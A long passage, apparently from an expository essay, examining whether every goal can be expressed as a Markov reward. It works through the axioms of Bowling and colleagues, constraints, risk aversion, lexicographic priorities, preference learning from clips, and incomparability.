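Finally, they take "well thought of" to mean that for every goal there are functions r and γ that rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

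These definitions allow a reward to leave some policies unranked. If one policy's running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another's are 0, 1, 0, 1, …, neither stays ahead permanently, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. But such gaps arise only because the policies run forever. They cannot represent a dispatcher who is undecided between two finite routes, because completeness applies to all gambles on finite histories.

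If the reward can depend on the whole history, the four axioms are enough for the hypothesis to hold, because the reward can be the change in utility at each step. A reward that depends only on the current step requires another axiom.

### How gambles express "twice as much"

The extra axiom has to compare the sizes of preferences without assuming that numbers for them exist. Bowling and colleagues use gambles to do this. Suppose the dispatcher's preference for Road over Market is twice as strong as her preference for Park over Canal. In terms of utilities, this means

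u(Road) − u(Market) = 2 × (u(Park) − u(Canal))

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 3 gives

⅓u(Road) + ⅔u(Canal) = ⅓u(Market) + ⅔u(Park)

Each side is the utility of a gamble, so the equation describes an indifference between two gambles:

⅓Road + ⅔Canal ~ ⅓Market + ⅔Park

With the utilities from her break-even points, both gambles are worth ⅔, so the claim is true. "Better by twice as much" therefore has a meaning for anyone who can compare gambles. To express a factor of α instead of 2, the designer replaces the weights ⅓ and ⅔ with 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α).

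### Temporal γ-indifference and the reward theorem

Write t·A for the gamble in which step t happens first and A follows. Temporal γ-indifference requires that for every step t there is a single number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

The axiom means that placing t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their utility by γ(t), whatever A and B are. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom applies to a fair coin toss between two histories, one of which begins with an extra step t. It requires that the dispatcher not care which history gets the extra step, even if she much prefers one history to the other.

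Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are functions r and γ such that the utility u, with the empty history worth 0, follows the rule

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Suppose a step t has r(t) = 2 and γ(t) = 0.5, and two histories have u(h₁) = 4 and u(h₂) = 1. Placing t in front gives u(t·h₁) = 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and u(t·h₂) = 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which halves the gap between the histories from 3 to 1.5. The weights in the axiom are ⅔ and ⅓, and the two gambles it compares have the same value, since ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3 and ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ × 4 = 3.

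The proof is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function, and its zero point can be the empty history. Let r(t) be the utility of a history that consists only of t. Now apply temporal γ-indifference to a history h and the empty history. Multiplying the resulting equation by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the rule. For the other direction, the rule implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h. It therefore has the same value for h₁ as for h₂, and rearranging that equation gives the axiom for histories. Averaging extends it to gambles.

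The two-state task, in which the agent should use each action once, violates the axiom. Action b must be better than a if the first action was a, and worse if the first action was b. The axiom only allows the difference in value between them to be multiplied by a non-negative number, which cannot reverse which one is better.

The theorem also leads to Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for finding the reward. The algorithm sorts histories that consist of one step or of the same step twice, and uses break-even points to calculate their utilities. Ten possible observations and four actions give 40 steps, so there are 80 such histories, plus the empty one. The utility of a single step, u(t), is its reward, r(t). Since the rule gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount factor is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. The step above has u(t) = 2 and u(t·t) = 3, so its discount factor is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. If a step has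 a reward of 0, this calculation fails and the designer has to compare other histories that begin with that step.

The person with the goal may observe more than the agent does, so Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who ranks histories of her own observations and sends rewards to the agent. If she can see which action the robot took earlier, her preferences may satisfy the fifth axiom over her own observations even though they violate it over the robot's observations.

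However, the theorem requires two numbers per step, r and γ, while the hypothesis refers to only one signal. Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discount factors before she sends it, so that the agent only has to add up what it receives. The step with r(t) = 2 then gives a reward of 2 at the start of a history but 1 after a step with a factor of 0.5. The agent now receives a single number per step, but that number depends on the past unless all the factors are 1. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* concludes more cautiously that preferences of this kind may need a reward multiplier as a second signal.

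### Related axioms

Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier attempts to extend the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to sequences of decisions. One is *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. The other is by Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. Each of these conditions, added to the four axioms, gives a different form of utility:

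| Source | Added condition | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Consistency of plans over time, with states that include the relevant past | r + γ × expected later utility, with γ > 0 |
| *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* | Memorylessness | r + γ × later utility, with γ > 0 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | r + γ × later utility, with 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1 |
| *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* | Additivity | r + later utility |
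| *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* | Path-obliviousness | Value of the last state minus value of the first |

Memorylessness is the easiest of these conditions to judge. It requires that the past not affect which of two futures is better if both start from the same state. The dispatcher then ranks the same gambles in the same order before and after a step t. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles in the same order differ only in their zero point and unit. The shift of the zero point is the reward for t, and the change of unit is the discount factor for t.

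Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. Their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at 0. If γ(t) is 0, all futures after step t are equally good, even if one would be better than another without that step, which violates memorylessness.

Additivity is a stronger condition and makes the value of a trajectory the sum of its rewards. Suppose a robot can begin a trip with leg X, which is worth 3, or leg Y, which is worth 2, and finish it with a leg worth 10 or one worth 9. Under additivity, X and the better final leg are together worth 13, while Y and the worse one are worth 11. Under memorylessness alone, X might multiply the value of the final leg by 0.1 and Y might multiply it by 1. The first trip is then worth 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 and the second 2 + 9 = 11. An engineer who uses an undiscounted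 reward therefore assumes that she can choose the best option for each part of a trip separately.

Path-obliviousness means that only the start and end of a trajectory matter. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* gives chess and tennis as examples and contrasts them with gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. A dispatcher with path-oblivious preferences would be indifferent between all four routes, because they start at the same depot and end at the same door.

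Pitis compares prospects rather than trajectories. A prospect is a state together with the policy the agent will follow from it. This avoids an ambiguity in comparing trajectories: if a robot crosses on red and no car comes, a person has to decide whether to judge what happened or what could have happened. The main additional axiom, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank its future plans in the same order before and after it takes an action, as long as it has not yet seen the result. Pitis concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences between prospects. An agent chooses only between prospects that start in its current state, and a person who labels clips sees only what happened.

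The states in this approach can include the past. Pitis treats two histories as the same internal state if they end in the same environment state and the person would rank all future plans the same way after either one. This removes the problem of the two-state task, though there can be infinitely many internal states even if the environment has only a few states.

Pitis also shows that a fixed discount factor is too restrictive. In one example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. It can jump down from the high path to the middle one and from the middle to the low one, but cannot climb back up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis assigns utilities to four walks that include jumps as well. With γ = 0.9 and one state per path, the rewards that fit the optimal behaviour give staying on the high path a value of −30 and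 staying on the middle path a value of −20, which reverses their order. This reversal happens with every fixed factor below 1, even though the original utilities satisfy all of Pitis's axioms.

However, a fixed discount factor is enough if the designer cares only about the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward under which the designer's most preferred policy is optimal and has the correct value. The reward may still rank the other policies incorrectly, which matters because a learning agent may never find the best one.

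The axioms also allow a factor above 1. Earlier work by Meyer and Epstein excluded this by assuming that no trajectory has unlimited utility. If a step has no reward and a factor of 2, repeating it before a trajectory worth 1 gives utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot make the same opening move on every turn, and requires only that the effect of the distant future eventually disappears. Bowling and colleagues define a cumulative sum as having a factor of at most 1, so their theorem excludes some preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and memorylessness.

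All of these conditions resemble the stationarity axiom that the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1960, when he gave the first axioms for discounted utility over time. The axiom requires that if two streams of outcomes share a beginning, changing that shared beginning does not change which stream is better. According to Pitis, most work in this tradition considers streams of income or consumption that involve no chance. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the standard theorems about additive utility also assume that any outcome in one period can follow any outcome in another, but a robot's next step has to start where its last one ended.

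### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho hold that the meaning of a reward lies in the preferences it represents. They compare its numbers to the syntax, or form, of a sentence, so changing the numbers without changing the goal is like paraphrasing the sentence.

Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she also rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. She can then collect reward indefinitely by alternating slow and fast days. If she adds a matching penalty for getting slower, the gains and losses cancel and her original goal is unchanged. In 1999, Andrew Ng and co-workers showed that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged only if they take this form, a difference between values assigned to successive states.

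This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which leaves only the unit of the reward open. The theorem uses preferences between all histories, including single steps and histories with different starts. If the dispatcher compares only complete trips from the depot to the door, and there is no discounting, such extra rewards add the same total to every trip. She can therefore change the rewards for individual steps without changing how they rank the trips.

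If reward is a notation for goals, the reward hypothesis is a claim about which goals it can express. Abel and Ho list other notations, including temporal logic formulas and averages of reward, and classify many of them as more expressive than Markov rewards. They note that Markov rewards are convenient for computation because an agent can calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. This is a good reason to use rewards, but it does not show that they can express every goal. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a theory of goals should adopt.

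### Whether goals satisfy the axioms

Psychologists have often found that people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird, and reply that stating a goal is different from acting to achieve it. A dispatcher who sends the robot down Road out of habit may still have a goal that ranks Park higher. A 2002 review by Shane Frederick and co-workers found little empirical support for discounted utility as a model of human behaviour. Pitis similarly treats departures from that model as the expected result of limited reasoning.

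This reply correctly holds that inconsistent behaviour does not imply inconsistent goals. People can fail to achieve what they want, and if every choice revealed a goal, no choice could be called a mistake. But the reply does not show that the goals themselves satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds "under the presumption that all goals and purposes can be rationally expressed". They include completeness and transitivity in rationality, so they assume what a critic of these axioms would dispute.

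Goals are also harder to separate from behaviour than the reply suggests, because answering questions about a goal is itself behaviour. The algorithm above needs the dispatcher to rank histories and report break-even points. If her answers conflict, she may have made a mistake, which she can correct by reviewing them. But if she understands the question, has all the facts and still does not rank Road against Park, the completeness axiom itself is the only reason to insist that her goal contains a ranking she cannot find.

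Defenders can argue for some of the axioms separately. For transitivity, they can argue that someone with cyclic preferences would accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. For independence, Bowling and colleagues appeal to sequential consistency, which requires that the better way to continue a possible history remains better once that history is certain. Their example of a violation is someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but would rather take the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. They consider sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence. However, independence implies sequential consistency and they do not show the reverse, so a person can accept sequential consistency without accepting independence.

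Pitis argues that without strong assumptions about preferences, past behaviour would reveal little about future behaviour, and an agent could not learn what people want. This gives a designer a practical reason to assume the axioms when building a system, even if she doubts that they describe every goal.

David Abel, who co-wrote the paper with Bowling, has since taken a more cautious position. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that a designer who writes a Markov reward forces her goal to satisfy the five axioms and should ask whether that is appropriate. Their main concern is completeness. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they ask what common measure could be used to compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast. They recommend keeping reward as one way to express goals and remaining open to others.

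Temporal γ-indifference needs a separate defence even if the other four axioms are requirements of rationality. Bowling and colleagues show that it identifies the preferences a per-step reward can express, but they do not argue that a person who violates it is irrational. Pitis argues that rational planning requires dynamic consistency, but only when the states include everything about the past that affects the person's preferences.

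## The view that goals can be rational and still exceed a per-step reward

A dispatcher may rank every route, and every gamble between routes, without gaps or cycles and still have a goal that no Markov reward can express. Critics with this view accept completeness and transitivity, but they argue that some of what a reasonable person wants from a robot's behaviour cannot be broken down into one number per step. Some also reject independence or continuity.

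Vamplew and colleagues (2022) dispute the assumption in *Reward is enough* that the reward an intelligent agent maximises can be a single number. They argue for a list of rewards, one for each objective. They also consider a single number too risky for very capable agents, because it could lead to unsafe or unethical behaviour.

A list of rewards does not determine which of two policies is better, so the designer also needs a rule for combining them. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate consider rules that rank all policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward for the same environment can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also reproduces it. This excludes a rule that ranks policies by their lowest expected return, except in degenerate cases. For example, if a robot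 serves two districts and the dispatcher wants the worse-served one to do as well as possible, the best next delivery can depend on which district has received fewer parcels so far.

### Limits on an average

Designers often set a limit instead of a price. They may want as many deliveries as possible, provided that the average number of complaints stays below some level. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, an agent goes left (L) or right (R) twice, which gives four possible histories:

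| History | Total base reward r₁ | Total second reward r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximize expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at 0 or more. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A averages ½ for r₁ and 0 for r₂, so it meets the limit. B averages 1 and −1, so it fails, and A is better. Then replace each option with a coin toss between itself and RR. The toss with A averages ¼ and ½, and the toss with B averages ½ and 0. Both meet the limit, but the toss with B is now better because its expected r₁ is higher, and this reversal violates independence.

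Continuity also fails, although Bowling and colleagues' example needs a correction. They treat RR as a history that breaks the limit, but its r₂ is 1, so I use LL instead. Let D be an even chance of LR or RR, which averages 0 on both r₁ and r₂. Then A is better than D, and D is better than LL. Continuity requires some gamble between A and LL that is exactly as good as D. No such gamble exists, because any chance of LL pushes the average r₂ below 0 and makes the gamble worse than D, while a gamble with no chance of LL is just A, which is better than D.

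Engineers often replace the limit with a weight λ on r₂ and maximise r₁ + λr₂. At λ = ½, the histories LL, RL and RR all have a return of ½. The best policy within the limit, an even chance of RL or RR, is then optimal, but so is always choosing RL, which breaks the limit. A lower weight favours LL and RL, and a higher weight favours RR. A different reward would not help, even one that depended on the whole history, because a random mixture can have the highest expected return only if every history in it has the highest return.

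Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always express goals in their sense. Whether this is a fault in the problem or in the axioms depends on the purpose of the limit. If a city allows a fleet one complaint per hundred trips, the fleet's record over the year matters. The designer can treat that year as one long trajectory and use a utility function that gives a low value to any year with too many complaints. This argument is convincing for fleets, but it is weaker for a single trip with a maximum acceptable probability of harm, because that limit applies to the gamble itself.

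### Aversion to risk

Many people would prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Expected-utility theory represents this preference with a concave function of the reward, which flattens as the reward grows. If that function is the square root, the sure option has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. An engineer might therefore look for a second Markov reward whose return is the square root of the original's.

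Skalse and Abate prove that there is none if γ is at least 0.5 and every infinite sequence of state–action pairs counts as a trajectory. Under these conditions, if two Markov rewards order all trajectories alike, their returns satisfy

G₁ = a + b·G₂, with b > 0

The second return can therefore differ from the first only in its zero point and unit. This excludes the square root and the other standard risk-averse functions (exponential, logarithmic and quadratic), because they keep the order of the trajectories but change the relative sizes of the gaps between their returns.

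The order fixes the returns once both rewards are rescaled so that the worst state–action pair earns 0 and the best earns 1. The worst and best pairs are the same under both rewards, because repeating one pair forever gives a trajectory and the two rewards order such trajectories alike. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a third pair earns ⅔ under the first reward. Repeating it forever gives a return of 4/3. Alternating between the best and worst pairs, starting with the best, gives 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …, which is also 4/3. The two trajectories must also tie under the second reward, so the third pair earns ⅔ there too. When γ is at least 0.5, sequences of the best and worst pairs can produce every return between the lowest and the highest, so the same argument applies to every pair.

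Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on γ, but an example shows that it needs some condition of that kind. With γ = 0.1 and three actions, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 0, 1, 3 order all trajectories the same way, because the first difference between two trajectories outweighs everything that follows. Yet no change of zero point and unit turns one set of returns into the other.

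The condition on trajectories matters more in practice. Most sequences of states are impossible in any given town, since a robot cannot jump from the depot to the far bank of the canal. If only possible trajectories count, the theorem can fail. In an environment shaped like a tree, a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the returns, because only one path leads to each state and so the state identifies everything that happened before it. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and that the resulting reward would not work in another one. They are right, but the exception also shows that the difficulty comes from states that do not identify what happened before them.

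A risk-averse agent needs this information because past reward changes which gambles are worthwhile. Suppose the robot with the square-root utility has already earned 20. The sure 5 would bring its utility to √25 = 5, while the gamble would bring it to √31 or √20 with equal probability, an average of about 5.02. The robot should now gamble, although it should have declined the same gamble at the start.

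Other forms of risk aversion violate more axioms than temporal γ-indifference. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Its objective is the mean of the total reward minus λ times the variance. If it always chooses 1, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it chooses whichever reward it didn't receive first, the total is always 1, which is better when λ is above 2. They attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and solve it by adding the first reward to the state.

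That gives the agent the right policy, but it does not reproduce the objective's ranking of all policies. With λ = 2, an even chance of a total of 0 or 2 scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than a certain 0. Adding a chance of a better total has made the prospect worse, which violates independence and is hard to defend as rational. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point to a more plausible violation, the choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people refuse to trade a certain large prize for a gamble with a small chance of nothing, but accept the equivalent trade when both options already carry a large chance of nothing.

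### Objectives with different discount rates

Even a plain weighted sum can exceed a Markov reward if the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values:

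| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it has the same options with the same values, so it plays again. If it keeps recalculating this way, it never works and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

No Markov reward can produce these values. The last two plans both begin with a day of play. Removing that day turns them into "always work" and "play once, then always work" and reverses their order, which temporal γ-indifference rules out.

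The general derivation starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each objective and the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the combined preferences are indifferent whenever every objective is. Then the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Take two plans whose values differ by Δ₁ on the first objective and Δ₂ on the second, and put the same step in front of both. The combined difference changes as follows:

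w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ becomes w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

For a Markov reward, the second expression must be γ times the first, with the same γ for every pair of plans. This requires γ = γ₂ when only Δ₁ is zero, and γ = γ₁ when only Δ₂ is zero. Pitis uses gambles over plans to construct pairs of both kinds, so a Markov reward requires the two discount factors to be equal.

The conflict can occur whenever an agent serves several people. Pitis mentions a household robot that works for a couple, who have no reason to be equally patient. An agent with memory can solve the problem by storing only one extra number per objective. In the example, the agent can use a discount factor of 0.9 for everything if the reward for play is also multiplied by 5/9 each day. Play is then worth 0.5 on the first day and about 0.28 on the second, compared with 0.3 for work, so the agent plays once and then works. But an agent that starts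 a day later will play on that day, and the designer has to decide which starting date counts. Pitis also considers whether there might be one correct rate of time preference for everyone, which would remove the conflict, but leaves the question open.

### Absolute priorities

Suppose the dispatcher always prefers the route with the lower risk of injury and considers speed only if the risks are equal. This lexicographic ordering is complete and transitive. If risk can take any value in an interval, no utility function represents it, let alone a Markov reward. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard proof in 1954:

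- Assume that a utility function u exists. For each level of risk x, compare a five-minute trip with a ten-minute trip. The faster one is better, so u(x, 5) > u(x, 10), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
- If x is a lower risk than y, the slow trip at x is better than the fast trip at y. The whole gap for x therefore lies above the gap for y, so gaps for different risks never overlap.
- Every gap contains a fraction, and because the gaps do not overlap, each level of risk gets a different one. But an interval contains uncountably many levels of risk, and there are only countably many fractions.

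Gambles cause the same problem with only three outcomes: a fast safe trip, a slow safe trip and an accident. If the dispatcher refuses any additional chance of an accident, they must prefer the slow safe trip to a fast trip with accident probability p, for every p above zero. As p approaches zero, the expected utility of the risky fast trip approaches the utility of the fast safe trip, which is higher than that of the slow safe trip. No utilities can satisfy all these comparisons, because giving safety absolute priority over speed violates continuity.

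Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and kept the other axioms. His utilities are lists of numbers instead of single numbers. The dispatcher averages each entry over the possible outcomes, compares the first entries, and looks at the next only if they tie. Here the first entry could be −1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, and the second could be minus the travel time. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident then makes a trip worse than any safe trip, however slow.

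Few people hold such a goal literally, because two real policies hardly ever have exactly the same accident risk, so speed would almost never matter. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, therefore treat small differences in the higher objective as ties. They applied their method to decisions about 3,942 donated livers in the United States. They found that if one patient's need exceeded another's by more than 65 days of expected survival without a transplant, almost no difference in benefit could compensate. A model with a single linear reward missed this threshold, because it lets a large enough benefit outweigh any need. The result fits the American rules, which base the order of offers on how sick each patient is, so it is good evidence that institutions use priorities but weaker evidence of what individual doctors value.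 Hüyük and colleagues also show that preferences can cycle when small differences are treated as ties.

### Best policies without a reward

An agent could still pursue such goals if a best policy exists and can be found. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup study this in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), starting from preferences over probability distributions on trajectories and assuming no reward. Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose the dispatcher wants the robot to inspect a side street as rarely as possible but considers never inspecting it the worst policy. An inspection probability of 1 per cent is better than 2 per cent, and half a per cent is better still. The dispatcher can compare any two policies, but no policy is best because any inspection probability above zero can be lowered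 further.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup prove that a best policy exists if the preferences also satisfy consistency, a condition related to independence. Roughly, replacing one branch of a gamble with something at least as good must not make the whole gamble worse. The agent can then work backwards, picking the best final action after each possible history, then the best action before that, and so on. Improving a later step never undoes an earlier improvement, so the resulting policy is optimal, and it never needs to randomise.

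Lexicographic goals meet this condition although they have no scalar utility over gambles, so a ranking of gambles can be good enough for planning even when no reward represents it. The constrained goal above violates the condition, and its best policy must randomise. Even then, a designer may not need a scalar reward. Skalse and Abate suggest estimating a policy's expected return on each objective and adjusting the policy step by step to increase any differentiable function of those returns.

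### Where a clip leads

People who compare short clips seem to judge them partly by where they lead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three scores for a clip that passes through the states s₀ to s_T:

- Partial return: the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- Regret: the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps. V*(s) is the expected future return from state s if the agent acts optimally, and Q*(s, a) is the same quantity if it first takes action a. A lower regret is better.
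- Bootstrapped return: the partial return plus V(s_T), the person's own estimate of the future return from the last state.

Knox and co-workers proposed the regret model in 2022. Suppose the robot earns 20 for a delivery and loses 1 per minute, without discounting, and a person who knows the town watches three clips of three minutes each:

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
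| Starts 5 minutes from the door and approaches it | −3 | 0 | 15 |
| Starts 5 minutes from the door and moves away | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| Starts 12 minutes from the door and approaches it | −3 | 0 | 8 |

Partial return scores all three clips equally. Regret measures the quality of the decisions, so it ranks the third clip above the second, while bootstrapped return measures the overall prospects and reverses that order. In a deterministic environment, regret is the value of the first state minus the bootstrapped return, so the two models can disagree only about clips that start in different states.

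Knox and colleagues tested regret against partial return by having people compare clips from a simulated delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. This is direct evidence against partial return but weaker evidence for regret as a general model, because people who have learned the rules of a simple game mostly know which actions are good.

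The regret model can infer the wrong reward when a person has false beliefs. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly thinks that the left edge connects to the right prefers a clip of the robot moving left. An engineer who knows that the left edge is a dead end, and interprets this choice as low regret, will infer that the person values being at that edge. An engineer who uses bootstrapped return instead attributes the mistake to the estimate V and infers the correct reward.

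Marklund and Van Roy prove a theorem about a person whose preferences over infinite trajectories can be expressed by a Markov reward, and who judges each clip by how she imagines it will continue. If the starting point has no long-run effect on the future she imagines, then whenever a reward and a value estimate together fit all her clip preferences, that reward expresses her goal. In simulations on a five-by-five grid, their method recovered the same reward from two artificial judges with different beliefs about the walls. It needed about 15,000 comparisons from each judge to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster if both clips ended in the same state, because the value estimates then cancel. The simulations involved no people, so they show only that the method works if people judge clips this way, which they may not.

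These findings do not weaken the reward hypothesis, since the theorem assumes a Markov reward for complete behaviour. But they undermine the common inference that a person's goal is the cause when her choices between clips do not fit a sum of rewards. The cause may instead be her expectations.

### What memory can repair

Defenders of reward can answer several of these cases by adding memory to the state. For risk aversion, the state needs only the reward earned so far, w. When the robot with the square-root utility earns r, its reward can be the change in utility, √(w + r) − √w. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) builds a general method on this idea. The state includes a stock, a running summary of past rewards that earlier researchers had used mainly for measures of risk. The algorithm tracks the whole probability distribution of the return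 instead of its average. An earlier method without a stock could optimise only expected utilities, and the square-root example suggests it could not optimise all of those.

Stock augmentation supports the defenders only in part. The agent still receives one number per step, but its goal need not be to maximise the expected sum of those numbers. The designer can instead ask it to maximise, for instance, the average return over the worst tenth of outcomes.

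Adding memory to the state does not allow a reward function to express a limit on an average, because that goal violates independence whatever the state contains. Nor does it allow one to express an absolute priority over gambles, because no finite penalty is large enough for every probability. In both cases, a defender of reward functions has to argue that the preferences are irrational or accept a reward that makes a good policy optimal but ranks some others incorrectly. Skalse and Abate reject the second option because a learning agent rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

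Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal that memory does not capture. A modal task, such as "always be able to return to the depot", depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Two robots in different towns can have identical histories, but if a one-way gate prevents one from returning, only the other meets the requirement. In any known environment, some Markov reward ranks policies correctly, but no single Markov reward does so in all environments unless the task does not actually depend on the environment. This matters for a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real town, where the gates may differ.

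Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over histories, so on their definition the two robots do equally well and the instruction is not a goal. That conclusion seems hasty, since a dispatcher can have good reasons to keep the option of recalling a robot. If she wants that option because she may need the robot back, she can recall it at random during training and reward it for returning. An ordinary reward then gives the robot a reason to avoid one-way gates. If she wants the option for its own sake, rewards based only on what happened leave out part of her goal.

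## The view that preferences over behaviour are only partly ordered

Most critics of per-step rewards still assume that a dispatcher can rank any two routes. Advocates of partial orders drop this assumption, called completeness, but keep transitivity. Leaving two routes unranked doesn't make a person's judgements conflict the way a cycle does. Drago and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose utility theorem assumes completeness, questioned it themselves.

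### The small-improvement argument

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed the best-known argument for such gaps. Suppose the dispatcher scores each route for speed and safety, with higher scores being better:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 8 | 3 |
| Canal | 6 | 4.5 |
| Park | 4 | 6 |
| Market | 3 | 3 |

She knows these scores and still has no preference between Road and Park. The city then repairs a stretch of pavement, which saves the robot six seconds and raises Road's speed to 8.1. She prefers the repaired Road to the old one, since it is faster and equally safe, but she still does not prefer it to Park. If the old Road and Park were equally good, by transitivity anything better than the old Road would also be better than Park. So they were not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incomparable.

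Chang agrees that neither Park nor Road is better and that they are not equally good, but she denies that they are incomparable. Park is clearly better than Market, which is as safe as Road but much slower. If Market became faster in tiny steps, it would eventually match Road's speed. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable options incomparable, so Park must also be comparable with Road. She concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Her premise resembles the claim that removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, which, applied repeatedly, implies that a single grain is a heap. Even if her argument succeeds, a reward function cannot represent parity either.

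John Broome's rival explanation is that "better than" is vague. If Road gets much faster, it is clearly better than Park, and if it gets much slower, Park is clearly better. In between, Broome holds, it is neither true nor false that Road is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man is bald. Advocates of incomparability say it is false that Road is better.

Broome argues that their range of speeds, where it is false that Park is better and false that Road is better, would need sharp edges. Suppose the upper edge is blurred, so that at a speed of 9 it is false that Park is better but unclear whether Road is. The case for calling Road better is then stronger than the case for calling Park better. Broome infers that Road is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. Since sharp edges are implausible, he concludes that the whole range is vague. One can resist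 the inference, because the stronger case for calling Road better might not be enough to make it better.

An engineer can use the same mathematics for both views. On a common theory of vagueness, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a claim is true if it is true on all of them. If each precise meaning of "better" ranks all the routes, the comparisons that hold on every meaning form a partial order.

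Uncertainty about a correct ranking has different consequences. Suppose the dispatcher believes that there is a right penalty for a crossing and thinks it equally likely to be one minute or three. Road's return is then 11 or 5 and Park's is 9 or 7, so both average 8. She may say, both before and after the repair, that she can't tell which is better, so her answers match those in the small-improvement argument. But if she maximises her expected return, she will choose Road after the repair raises its average to 8.1. An ordinary utility function can represent her choices, and accident figures might settle which penalty is right. The small-improvement argument therefore rules out a judgement that the routes are tied, but it shows a gap in her goals only if she would still be undecided once she knew all the facts.

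### From one utility function to a set

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot compare every pair of gambles. If there are finitely many outcomes and the other axioms hold, with a suitable form of continuity, then some utility function u has these properties:

- If A ≻ B, then u(A) > u(B).
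- If A and B are equally good, then u(A) = u(B).

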